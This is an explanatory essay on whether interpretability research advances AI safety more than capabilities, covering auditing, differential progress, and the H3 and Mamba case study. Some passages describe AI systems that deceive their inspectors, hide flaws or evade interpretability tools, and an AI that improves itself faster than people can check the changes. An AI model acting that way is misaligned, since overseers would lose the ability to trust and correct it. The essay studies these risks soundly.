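# Does interpretability research advance AI safety more than AI capabilities?

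## What does it mean for interpretability to help safety more than capabilities?

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, and almost every leading AI system of the 2020s, including chatbots, runs on one. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned. Many people enter the field because they expect it to make AI safer. Some critics think the same knowledge will help companies build more powerful AI, or release it earlier, and that the added danger could exceed the protection. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the mechanistic branch, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding models makes them safer.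 Addressing the critics' worry also requires comparing the safety gained with the danger added, because understanding could make a model somewhat safer but so much more powerful that the world becomes more dangerous overall.

### Why trained networks are opaque

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei contrasts neural networks with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function into it. But Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concedes that when such a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another.

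The reason lies in how developers make these systems. They choose the network's general layout, the data and a training procedure. The procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the error slightly smaller. The result is billions of weights that together do the job, with no document explaining how. Chris Olah, who did much to found the mechanistic branch, points out in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that nobody can write a program that classifies images well, yet people can train a network that becomes one.

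The resulting methods can be quite unlike anything a person would try. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network used a procedure based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers recognised the procedure only after analysing the network's internals.

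### What interpretability researchers do

As a neural network processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Much interpretability research consists of reading or altering these numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues mention sentence length as an early example. The researcher runs thousands of sentences through the network, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to predict each sentence's length from them. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer carries information about length. But Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations rather than causes, so the network may not use that information.

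Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a way to search without a list of suspects. It deals with a difficulty called superposition: networks represent more concepts than they have units, so a single unit responds to a jumble of unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations x as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

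‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where the first term penalises poor rebuilding, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The features that come out are often nameable. Amodei gives the example of one for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the catalogue is far from complete.

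Circuit analysis traces how features act on one another. In Amodei's account, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". The researcher can see that the model used an intermediate step, which the answer alone could not show because the model could have produced the same answer from a memorised phrase.

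Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In the simplest form, the researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, representing some concept, to the activations at one layer. Anthropic did something similar when it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

None of these methods is inherently a safety method. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as more precise control and improved network design. By that definition, a success in interpretability can advance either safety or capabilities, depending on who uses it.

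### The terms of the comparison

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not it does what people want. Safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, either by acting against their makers' intentions or by serving someone who misuses them. A single result can fall under both definitions, because the first is based on ability and the second on purpose.

Suppose a safety researcher builds a tool that finds the training examples that make a chatbot flatter its users. A product team then uses the tool to find the examples that make the chatbot bad at arithmetic, and releases a model that is better at it. This improvement is called capability spillover, which is a gain in capabilities that safety-motivated research causes as a side effect.

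How much that spillover matters depends on what would have happened without the tool. If the product team would have found the bad arithmetic examples three months later by ordinary testing, the tool advanced capabilities by only three months. The same reasoning applies to the safety benefit, though people use it less often there. If ordinary testing would also have exposed the flattery, the safety gain is small too.

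The net sign of a line of research is whether it lowers or raises total risk, counting all its effects. This is broader than whether it helps safety more than capabilities. Barez and colleagues list several dangers of mechanistic interpretability that involve no gain in capabilities: false confidence from a partial or wrong explanation, misuse of the methods by attackers, and the diversion of resources from other safety work. Research with almost no capabilities spillover could therefore still raise total risk.

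### Differential progress

The standard for judging such trade-offs comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued there that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, but that people have some power over how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He regarded developments that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, except when responsible countries make them. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on *Differential progress* extends the idea beyond technology, to hastening any progress that reduces risk and delaying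 any that increases it.

Applied to AI, the idea requires comparing when interpretability tools become reliable with when powerful AI arrives. Amodei's essay gives estimates for both. He would bet strongly that interpretability becomes a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035, and he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those figures, the tools would arrive three to nine years after powerful AI. If a research project brings the tools forward by s years and powerful AI forward by c years, the gap shrinks by s − c years. The project passes the relative test if s is larger than c.

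Judging by absolute progress can give a different verdict from the relative test, in either direction. If a project brings the tools forward by two years and powerful AI forward by one, it passes the relative test because it closes the gap by a year. But it also leaves a year less to prepare legislation, international agreements and other kinds of safety research, which gain nothing from the project. Someone who thinks those matter most could reasonably oppose it. If a project instead brings the tools forward by six months and AI forward by a year, the gap grows by six months. Safety still makes absolute progress, so a researcher who counts only the safety results, such as papers and working methods, will think the project went well.

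In Bostrom's neutral case, where s equals c, the gap stays the same, but everyone who depended on the lost calendar time is worse off. Much of the disagreement over interpretability depends on this, because people who put their hopes in technical tools tend to focus on the gap, while people who put them in politics or a pause have more reason to focus on how much time is left.

Deciding which technologies count as protective is already difficult. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, notes that Bostrom's own 2002 paper recommended promoting superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because it would help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it as protective now. Another of his examples is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts argued that a country behind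 such a shield would be more willing to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Interpretability could have a fairly similar effect, because a company that trusts its tools for inspecting models may be willing to release models it would otherwise have held back. Nielsen advises re-evaluating such classifications regularly and getting independent assessments from people with different outlooks.

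### How interpretability could raise or lower risk

Critics have described five main routes by which interpretability could raise risk through stronger or more widely used AI:

- Researchers who learn why a network works may be able to design better ones on purpose, a prospect Olah has treated as both a cost and a benefit.
- Knowledge of which data and components matter can improve training, as in a robotics result cited in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), where removing harmful demonstrations gave state-of-the-art performance with 33% of the original data.
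- Explanations can open markets that are closed to opaque systems, such as mortgage assessment, where Amodei notes that the law can require an explainable decision.
- An AI system with good tools for examining networks might use them to improve itself or its successors faster than people could check the changes.
- The field can draw talent and money into AI that would have gone elsewhere, and Amodei's essay both invites neuroscientists to join and promises that Anthropic will seek a commercial advantage from interpretability.

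On the safety side, the most direct hope is auditing, which means inspecting a model for faults before anyone relies on it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes how Olah's former team at OpenAI practised this as a game. One researcher secretly alters an image classifier, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague must then work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic later tried a version with a language model. A "red team" planted a fault, several "blue teams" hunted for it, and more than one succeeded. Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether they needed the tools.

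Detecting deception is harder than finding an ordinary fault, and many supporters consider it the main reason to do interpretability research. A deceptive model may behave well when tested, so behavioural tests are weakest at detecting deception. Amodei likens them to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Examining a model's internals offers another source of evidence, but Hubinger says the hope of using interpretability for auditing depends on the AI not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools.

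Interpretability might also help engineers fix a fault once they have found it. In principle, they could remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons, or suppress an unwanted behavior, without changing the rest of the model.

Finally, regulators could use evidence from interpretability. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models and report incidents. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools could spot reportable incidents and identify which features of an input led to them, but add that efforts to govern the most advanced AI rarely specify any concrete use for such tools. Amodei also sees a political benefit, because opacity makes it hard to produce definitive evidence that a model is dangerous, and it is hard to rally support for addressing the danger without that evidence.

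Auditing a model often also speeds its deployment. A bank that can set limits on a model's errors is safer than one that cannot, but it is also much more likely to deploy the model. Whether audits lower risk depends on how often they pass models that should have failed.

### How the argument developed

The dispute dates back to at least 2019, when Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published an account of Olah's position that Olah called pretty accurate. In that account, Olah thought interpretability probably does speed up capabilities, but he was willing to bet that the benefits outweigh this. The argument widened in 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where many safety researchers publish. Nate Soares warned there that interpretability might become dangerous if it went well, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether researchers should publish their findings,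 and a long post in August criticized almost every proposed account of how the field would reduce risk. In a 2025 essay, by contrast, Amodei called for much more investment, set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and described faster interpretability research as having few meaningful downsides. By 2026 the dispute had extended to whether developers should use interpretability tools to shape a model during training or reserve them for checking it afterwards.

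## Would understanding neural networks let people design AI deliberately?

AI researchers mostly improve their systems by trial and error. They change a network's layout or training, run it on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and keep whatever scores better. Deliberate design would mean building AI systems from an understanding of why they work. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger's account of Olah's reasons for doing interpretability, ranks deliberate design second in importance, after auditing. Olah accepted that deliberate design could also speed up capabilities, so he needed an argument that the speed-up was worth it.

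### Olah's argument

Olah expected engineers who know why a model works to know more about when it will fail. He also expected attitudes to change. In 2019 nobody found it strange to know nothing about a model's internals, and he compared this to a world where people have only ever built bridges by piling up wood. They might not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge, but once they had seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when the analysis was missing. He founded *Distill*, a journal for explanations of machine-learning systems, to push the field in this direction, because conferences gave credit mainly for record benchmark scores.

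Olah thought the main question about capabilities was whether people using interpretability to design networks can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network layouts and keeps the best.

If deliberate design based on interpretability produces better models than automated search, developers would adopt it and capabilities would advance faster. The field would also shift towards systems that people understand, which Olah expected to help significantly with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. If automated search works better, developers would ignore interpretability when they build models, so it would neither speed up capabilities nor cause that shift, though it would still be useful for auditing.

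This argument is appealing because the harm always comes with the benefit. But it doesn't show that the benefit is larger than the harm, which Olah only expects to be true.

### Competition from trial and error

In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah called architecture search and the existing style of research "formidable competitors" that principled design would need a lot of progress to match. He therefore thought interpretability would produce significant safety benefits before it accelerated capabilities, and that it had already produced some. He would have been more cautious about this argument if interpretability had already seemed to be accelerating capabilities.

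Steven Byrnes, another commenter, thought Olah was conflating understanding what a particular trained model's weights and activations are doing with understanding why a given architecture and training method work well. Byrnes considered the first great for safety, but thought the second helped capabilities a lot and safety not much. He also expected the field to work out good architectures by default, but thought it might not come to understand trained models unless people like Olah made that a priority. If he is right, interpretability mostly adds knowledge that would otherwise be missing, and does little to advance capabilities.

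Olah replied that many people expect understanding of models to drive understanding of architectures. A typical experiment tells the researcher only whether the error went up or down, which is one or two bits of information. Looking inside the resulting model could yield orders of magnitude more. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature form together in one specific place, so someone who wanted a model to be better at curvature could try adding neurons there. But his team spent a good deal of time on this, and the most they could say was "maybe". Meanwhile somebody else added more layers, tried a dozen other tweaks and got much better results, so a researcher can get better results by running more experiments, even while learning little from each.

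*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of ways to act on mechanistic findings, reports that models with transparency built into their architecture typically underperform opaque ones on large, complex tasks. This is fairly weak evidence against deliberate design as a way to improve capabilities, because the builders of those models accepted constraints to make them transparent. Some developers, including Goodfire, are pursuing deliberate design anyway. Goodfire uses the term "intentional design" to mean guiding how a model learns at every step of training.

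Trial and error may also become less practical as models grow. A commenter on Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) relayed the point that tinkering with larger models is harder and more expensive, which could lead researchers to look to interpretability for ideas. They would probably welcome such ideas. Olah had asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all said they wanted actionable steps for improving their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once it could provide those steps, but that it would then also help capabilities. The period in which interpretability helps safety while barely advancing capabilities may therefore end just as the field becomes popular.

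### Understood parts and the systems people build from them

Olah's good outcome has a hidden premise. It assumes that developers who build from parts they understand will understand the result.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) give a reason for doubt. They imagine a breakthrough on superposition that makes transformers, the standard architecture for language models, both more efficient and more interpretable. That might be better than getting the same capabilities through scale and trial and error. But they expect others to quickly combine or modify the architecture, again by trial and error, until it is less interpretable. A reply to their post argues that building a general AI out of understandable components still wouldn't let you understand the AI.

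At Stanford, Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small networks of seven architectures on associative recall for *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025). In this task, the network is given a list of pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", followed by C again, and must answer 3. At their best, transformers gave the correct answer a likelihood of 100%, and an architecture called Mamba reached 90.3%. H3 and Hyena, two architectures whose designs drew partly on interpretability research, reached only 1.8% and 29.9%.

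The team then looked at how the successful networks did it. They corrupted the letter in the relevant pair so the network could no longer answer, then copied activations from an uncorrupted run back into one position at a time to see where this restored the answer. In transformers, the answer returned when they restored the activations at the number next to the letter, which means the network had linked the two there and looked up the link later. Mamba is a state space model, a type of network named after the component that carries information along the sequence. In Mamba, a short convolution, which is a small filter that mixes each symbol with the few before it, linked the letter and number, and the state space component only retrieved the answer. Without the convolution, Mamba failed to learn the task at all. On a harder task with nested data, Mamba without the convolution learned a two-layer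 method similar to the transformer's.

Mamba's designers specified every one of its components, but that didn't determine which component would do which job after training. This counts against the premise. But the researchers did find out what the trained networks were doing, which they could not have learned from accuracy scores alone. It seems possible to understand a whole network, at least a small one trained on artificial tasks, but someone has to repeat the analysis after each change to the design. Whether developers would do that depends on whether a missing analysis would come to look alarming, as in Olah's bridge analogy.

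### Can some understanding be worse than none?

Raemon, a commenter on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, was suspicious of the argument because it seemed so clever, and described a scenario in which it fails. Opaque methods might never be able to reach general intelligence, while moderately well-thought-out designs might reach it without being reliable enough to align. Interpretability would then give people enough understanding to build general intelligence but not enough to make it safe.

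Hubinger thought such a barrier unlikely because evolution produced general intelligence by blind search, and opaque approaches to AI were already quite powerful in 2019. Later progress supports his view, as Barez and colleagues describe capabilities improving exponentially while methods for explaining models lagged behind. Raemon's worry would still apply without a barrier if partial understanding made powerful AI arrive sooner without making it much safer.

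Hubinger also responded to that. He argues that there are many paths to general AI, some shorter than others and some leading to systems that are easier to align. In his view, transparency research opens up paths that make alignment easier. Even if these paths are also shorter, people will take the fastest one anyway, so it is better for that one to be safer. This argument assumes that the new path is in fact safer, so the problem about parts and wholes applies here too. It also leaves out the calendar time lost if general AI arrives sooner.

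Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to calling the argument clever. In his view, people build useful things that do what they want by understanding how things work and combining them deliberately. Things combined randomly either don't work or have unintended side effects. He thinks this holds in basically every field of science and engineering, and that AI looks like an exception only because outsiders don't see the random combinations that failed. By this reasoning, the direct effect of better understanding is AI that does what people want. Shah steeply discounts indirect effects such as Raemon's scenario, which requires that there be a zone where people can build capable but unsafe systems and that the field has not yet entered it.

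Shah added that taking the zone seriously leads to odd advice. Since slow progress leads straight into it, the best plan would be either to race ahead on understanding and hope to skip the zone, or to work in secret until one can build something both capable and safe. He meant this as a sign that something was wrong with the scenario. Soares later seriously recommended something close to working in secret.

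Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had argued nearly the opposite of Shah's view of engineering in December 2017. He was responding to a conference talk in which the researcher Ali Rahimi likened machine learning to alchemy (Synced, 2017). LeCun wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thinks theorists rarely study a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. He also said the demand for theory had led researchers to abandon neural networks for a decade, even though the networks already worked.

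Gilbert, a critic quoted by VentureBeat, replied that that kind of engineering rested on well-understood natural science, so a dam builder can scale up from a stream to a river. Large language models, Gilbert said, have no such foundation. The argument fits dams better than steam engines, because the early engine builders lacked thermodynamics.

LeCun's historical examples make Shah's claim about every field look too strong, because people often get a device working before they understand it. But the examples also weaken Raemon's objection. If people tend to build powerful technology without a theory of it, interpretability contributes less to AI's power than Raemon fears. The examples don't address safety, since a device can work before anyone knows how to keep it from hurting people.

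AI may also differ from all of these cases in that it could hide its own flaws. Ben Pace, another commenter on Hubinger's post, argued that marginal gains in transparency don't translate into marginal gains in security. Olah believed people could in principle turn a network into readable code, perhaps as large as the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system). Pace called this "breathtakingly ambitious and incredibly useful", but noted that a large codebase is typically very hard to secure if nobody built it with security in mind. If advanced AI systems come to work against their overseers, people will need to understand them better to trust them than to use them, and Raemon's dangerous zone looks more plausible than Shah allows.

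### How much understanding safety requires

The stronger worry is that interpretability could enhance capabilities much more if it succeeds. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan published with their post, thinks it has barely done so yet because researchers are still very bad at it. He thinks alignment and detecting deception require a far better understanding of language models. People would probably need to understand them well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without numerical optimisation, and have it perform roughly as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

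Someone who understood neural networks well enough to design AI deliberately would very likely also know how to build better models. Bushnaq says researchers found the current architectures mostly through "not-very-educated guesswork", and he sees little sign that they are close to the best that existing hardware and data allow. In another comment, he describes alignment and capabilities as a single tech tree, a term from strategy games for a chart of which discoveries unlock which others. He compares this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors. He suspects that aiming a powerful AI is harder than creating one, so whoever solves alignment will probably have learned most of what it takes to build powerful AI along the way.

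How worrying this is depends on how much understanding safety requires. Writing GPT-2 by hand, Bushnaq's standard, is an extreme form of what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding. They contrast it with a pragmatic approach that judges methods by how well they do on specific safety tasks. Finding out whether a model is lying might take much less understanding than rewriting it would, just as a doctor can diagnose an infection without being able to build a body. Bushnaq would answer that tools so far below his standard are safe to publish but don't help much with alignment either. If a method that required far less understanding caught deception reliably, and kept doing so in more capable models, the central premise of his argument would be false.

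Soares reaches a similar conclusion without setting a technical standard. He supports interpretability research and considers it some of the best work that many people can pursue in small steps. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But if interpretability research succeeds enough to matter, he expects researchers to start stumbling on serious capability gains "before it saves us". He thinks they would then need to work in private, sharing results within a network of people who have committed not to use them to advance frontier capabilities.

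Olah and Soares appear to predict opposite orders of events, but they can both be right because they have different safety benefits in mind. Useful auditing might come first, then a large boost to capabilities, and finally enough understanding to control a dangerous AI. Their real disagreement is over how much the early benefits matter. If ordinary audits prevent most of the danger, the most important safety benefits come before the boost to capabilities, as Olah predicts. But if only deep understanding would prevent a catastrophe, the benefits of early audits won't make up for the faster capabilities progress that follows.

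In a reply to Soares, the commenter 1a3orn disputes the idea that interpretability advances through a few deep insights. Cars and software libraries became good because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. 1a3orn expects interpretability tools to improve the same way, and so thinks that keeping them secret would make them worse. 1a3orn would prefer a world where, in five years, capabilities are six months further ahead but everyone can look into their models fairly easily and does so to improve them, over one where capabilities are six months behind and the tools don't exist. 1a3orn admits, though, that this picture of gradual improvement could be wrong.

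### Whether the gains rise together

Hobbhahn and Chan think interpretability's potential effect on capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, because better tools yield better insights for both. On this view, the lack of capability gains so far isn't reassuring, because the tools may just be too far behind the best models to be useful for anything. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* gives this some support as of 2026. It argues that the field should show safety and performance improvements, and concedes that many lines of research lack evidence of them.

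But proportional gains don't by themselves make success dangerous. Suppose c, the speed-up of powerful AI in years, is always k times s, the speed-up of the safety tools. The gap between them then shrinks by

s − c = (1 − k)s

If k is one half, bringing the tools forward by four years brings AI forward by two, so the gap shrinks by two years. Doubling the field's success doubles that reduction. Success widens the gap only if k exceeds 1 from the start or rises above 1 as understanding deepens, which is roughly what Soares expects.

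The proportion could shift in safety's favour, most simply if Byrnes's two kinds of understanding stay separate, so that researchers learn what a trained model is doing without learning how to build a better one. Olah's curvature neurons suggest that the link between the two is real but, at least in 2019, too weak to compete. The proportion would also shift if capabilities researchers had a good substitute for interpretability and safety researchers didn't. Trial and error works tolerably well for raising a benchmark score, because anyone can see the score, but badly for removing deception, which tests can easily miss. The same insight could then save capabilities researchers a few months and safety researchers years.

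Interpretability research could instead advance capabilities more than safety if safety requires nearly complete understanding while capabilities benefit from any partial understanding. This is Raemon's scenario again, and it seems more likely the more one expects AI systems to hide things from their inspectors.

The ratio may also vary between solutions to the same problem. Hobbhahn and Chan say that a major breakthrough on superposition could greatly help people understand language models and might also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They think a sparse coding scheme, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight that lets people decode superposed features everywhere in a network. If they are right, researchers have some room to choose solutions that favor safety. Bushnaq doubts that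 researchers could make that choice in practice. He accepts that some insights may help one side a bit more than the other, but expects people to find out which ones only years after publication, when the field has worked out everything it can do with them.

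## Has interpretability research made AI systems more capable so far?

In 2023, Bushnaq and Soares both thought interpretability had so far done little for capabilities. People who disagree mostly cite H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language-model design published in December 2022 by a group based mainly at Stanford. The group credited Anthropic's interpretability team with part of the motivation for the design. A related design, Hyena, followed two months later. Alarm over H3 was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post on whether to publish interpretability findings.

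### How transformers copy earlier patterns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its predictions improve as a text goes on, because earlier names and patterns help it predict what follows. Researchers call this in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that one small mechanism might account for most of it.

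Transformers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The mechanism needs two of them, in different layers. The first attaches to every token a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head, finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token and makes the model more likely to predict that earlier token next. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "leys" follows "urs" whenever the name "Dursleys" appears, so after another "urs" the induction head makes "leys" a more likely prediction. But once induction heads had formed, models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

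"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers through training. Induction heads appeared abruptly and early, during the same period that the models gained over 75% of their eventual in-context learning. When the researchers removed these heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and the researchers called their case preliminary and indirect.

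They also tested the idea by changing the architecture. Each token has a key, a list of numbers by which later tokens can find it. The researchers blended each key with the previous token's key:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

where σ(α) is a proportion between 0 and 1 that the network learns. A normal one-layer transformer can't form induction heads, because one head has to feed another. With blended keys, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning. The team had used its understanding of a mechanism to predict the effect of a design change, which is what deliberate design requires, although it was testing a hypothesis and not trying to build a better model.

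Later work has strengthened the finding. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads in models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and they fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off an equal number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Someone planning a training run might conceivably use that, though it's a theoretical result about a minimal task.

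### From induction heads to H3

Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation for a text of n tokens grows as n². State space models instead carry a running summary through the text, and researchers can train them with fast Fourier transforms, so the computation grows only as n log n. At 65,536 tokens, n² is 4,096 times as large as n log₂ n, but the real difference in speed is much smaller because the operations take different amounts of time and chips handle attention very efficiently.

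State space models had this advantage before H3, but they predicted language worse than transformers did. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested state space models on two synthetic tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), citing the Anthropic paper as the reason to think these tasks mattered. In the induction head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of symbols and again at the end, and the model must produce the symbol that followed the marker the first time. The other task was associative recall, the pair-matching task from the seven-architecture comparison.

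Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that such models lacked ways to remember a token that follows a particular event and to compare tokens across a sequence, so they built H3 to do both. One component holds recent tokens, another stores information for the rest of the sequence, and H3 compares tokens by multiplying signals together. Like Anthropic's blended keys, the first component gives a single layer access to the previous token. The short convolution that Mamba turned out to depend on does a similar job.

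The team then trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly how many equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The task scores come from smaller, two-layer models.

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
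| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |

H3 on its own closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between Gated State Spaces and the transformer, which looks like a clear gain from designing for recall. But the versions that beat the transformer were hybrids that kept two attention layers, and it's much less clear that their lead came from H3's design. The H3 hybrid beat the transformer by 1.0 point, while a hybrid built from Gated State Spaces, which had failed both tasks, beat it by 0.8. So H3's design accounts for only about 0.2 points of the hybrid's lead, presumably because the two attention layers supply most of the missing recall. This is a single comparison at a small size, but it's the closest thing to a control in the paper.

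Fu and colleagues scaled the H3 hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters. It reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a standard text dataset, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. Little of this speed came from interpretability, because state space layers generate text quickly anyway. The team also developed a faster way to run Fourier transforms on graphics chips, which was unrelated to induction heads.

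### Hyena and the limits of the recall tests

Hyena generalised H3 and dropped attention altogether. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) described its test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder by using more symbols and much longer sequences. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%.

The results on real language were more modest. Hyena roughly matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20% less training computation at 355 million parameters, but saved almost no computation at around 150 million. It ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens, but was slower on sequences below about 4,000. All the language models in the paper had fewer than a billion parameters.

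Ten months later, a group that included some of the same researchers trained 17 language models and found that these designs still trailed attention (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023, *Zoology*). They compared the models' errors on different kinds of token, and 82% of the gap came from tokens that a model could have recalled from earlier in the text, though these made up only 6.4% of all tokens. A transformer with 70 million parameters was better at recall than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

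This was surprising, because H3 and Hyena had passed the recall tests almost perfectly. But those tests had only one question per sequence, always in the same place, and used fewer than 50 symbols. Ordinary text can require a model to recall several things at once, over varying distances, with a vocabulary of many thousands of symbols. When Arora and colleagues designed a test with several questions per sequence, the gap appeared. They traced the gap to the models' filters, which stay fixed whatever the text contains, and closed 97.4% of it by adding some attention that depended on the input.

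Recall therefore did turn out to matter, but the first designs based on that diagnosis did not perform well enough. It's also not clear that the diagnosis required interpretability. Arora and colleagues found the gap by sorting prediction errors, without examining internal computations, and they trace the study of associative recall back to 1969. Anthropic's work gave researchers a reason to treat recall as central to language modelling rather than as one test among many. That probably saved some time, but researchers comparing the two kinds of model would have had a good chance of noticing the same weakness without it.

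### What became of the line by 2026

H3's best-known descendant is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023. Dao had also co-led the work on H3. Gu and Dao adapted Mamba's basic block from H3's and tested Mamba on an induction head task. Their main change was to let the state space component adjust to its input, which addresses the kind of weakness that *Zoology* identified.

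Several companies have since released models that combine many Mamba layers with a few attention layers, a design similar to the H3 hybrid's. These include AI21's Jamba in 2024, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0 in 2025. The Evo models, which process very long DNA sequences, use descendants of Hyena. Architectures from this line of research are therefore now used at scale, though some people said in 2023 that none were. It is harder to establish whether the most capable models use them, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the architecture of their flagship models.

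Even if one of those flagship models contained Mamba layers, interpretability would deserve only part of the credit, because the mathematics of state space models and the code that made them fast came from elsewhere. Critics can fairly call H3 a case of spillover, since Anthropic's researchers wrote about induction heads partly for safety reasons and other people used the finding to build a better model. But the evidence that interpretability inspired H3 is much stronger than the evidence that it had a large counterfactual effect.

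### Improvements from less formal analysis

In some clearer examples, researchers looked inside a network, found a fault and fixed it. In 2016 image-generating networks often produced faint checkerboard patterns, and Augustus Odena, Vincent Dumoulin and Olah traced them to the operation the networks used to enlarge an image. The operation builds the larger image from overlapping patches, and when the patch size doesn't divide evenly by the step between patches, some pixels are covered by more patches than their neighbours. The researchers fixed this by enlarging the image with ordinary resizing and then applying a convolution. Their explanation led directly to the improvement, though it was a small one.

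In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, describes a more consequential case. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a method for seeing what an image classifier responds to, and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, then the field's main benchmark. Their pictures showed that an earlier network's first layers sampled images too coarsely, which led them directly to use smaller filters and move them in smaller steps.

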